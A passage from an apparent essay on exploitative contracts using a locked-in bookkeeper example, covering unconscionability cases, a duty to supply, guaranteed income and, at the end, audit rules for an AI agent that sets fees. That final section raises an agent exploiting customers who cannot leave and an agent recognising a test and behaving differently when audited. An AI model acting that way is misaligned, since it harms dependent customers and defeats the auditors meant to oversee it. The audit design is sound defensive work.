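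American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one that unreasonably favours one side and that the other side had no meaningful choice about accepting. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple living on welfare had agreed to pay $900 for a freezer worth at most $300, and credit charges and other extras brought the total above $1,200. They had already paid about $620. The New York court let them keep the freezer and pay nothing more. Changing the price was better for the couple than cancelling the sale, which could have meant losing the freezer.

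Canada's Supreme Court took a broad view of the doctrine of unconscionability in *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020). Uber's contract required a food delivery driver to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 up front. The court refused to enforce the clause and held that a weaker party needn't show that the stronger one meant to take advantage. This would help a customer whose fee was set by software that nobody at the company was monitoring. But she would have to pay for a lawsuit first, and courts are usually less willing to help businesses than consumers.

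A legal duty to supply would deal with the risk that a capped vendor leaves. English law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers, and many countries now require power and water companies to serve everyone in their area. The duty would work only with a price limit, since the vendor could otherwise quote the bookkeeper a million a month. With both rules, she could count on 3,900. But the regulator would have to let the vendor cover its costs, and a vendor that could never leave might decide not to come to a small town.

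Competition law imposes a much narrower duty. In *Oscar Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a dominant rival's home delivery scheme. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing would be unlawful only under strict conditions, including that the newspaper had no actual or potential substitute for the scheme. The bookkeeper can't leave her vendor, but it probably isn't dominant in its market.

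### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income is what Wood calls redistribution, which removes the hardship that makes a person exploitable without changing the exchange itself. Suppose the state pays the bookkeeper 1,000 a month whether or not she renews. Renewing is still worth 500 a month more to her than refusing, because she gets the income either way. But the payments would total 8,000 while she rebuilds. Together with the 4,000 that the firm earns, they would cover the 6,000 for new staff and leave her 750 a month to live on. If she can manage on that, she can rebuild, and the most she would pay for a two-year renewal drops from 4,500 a month to about 3,080, nearly as low as with portable records.

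The evidence that a guaranteed income gets people better terms is weaker. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, published in 2024, 1,000 lower-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. Those who got the larger sum worked a little over an hour less per week than the others, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. But 1,000 people scattered over two states can't pressure employers the way a whole workforce could, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if everyone could afford to refuse.

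The political theorist Stuart White objects that a basic income lets people who choose not to work exploit people who work. Carole Pateman answers that many people without paid jobs already contribute by caring for others at home. The objection hardly applies to the bookkeeper, who would use the money to keep working.

### Rules for an AI agent that makes offers

If the vendor lets an AI agent set fees and write to customers, it could build some protections into the agent, and an outside auditor could check them.

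The vendor could require eight months' notice of any steep price rise or end of service for customers who need that long to leave. It should build this requirement into the billing software, where the agent can't override it. An auditor could then compare the date of each notice with the date of the change. The auditor should also check response times and features, because an agent that can't raise the price without notice could make the service worse instead.

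To keep the agent from charging customers more because they need the service, the vendor could hide payroll, bank balances and export history from it when it quotes a fee. The agent might still guess who is stuck from other clues, such as how many years a customer has stayed. So the auditor could create pairs of test accounts that differ only in whether the firm still employs a bookkeeper, and compare the quotes after any discounts. If quotes for similar firms have a standard deviation of about 400, she would need about 250 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 100. She could also add a line such as "we can't manage without you" to half of the test conversations and see whether the fee goes up. Since the agent might recognise a test, she should also check whether real customers with high exit costs pay more than others who cost the same to serve.

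A customer who refuses an offer should lose only what the offer would have given her. If the bookkeeper won't sell her working notes for 12,000, her renewal fee and the speed of her support should stay the same. To check this, the auditor could randomly choose some test accounts to refuse an offer, then compare how the agent treats them with how it treats test accounts that accept. Records of real customers are weaker evidence, because those who refuse may differ in other ways from those who accept.

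These rules restrain the agent, but the company could still replace it or change its instructions the day after the audit. To protect the bookkeeper, the company would have to put the rules in her contract, where she could enforce them, and let the auditor see every later change to the agent.
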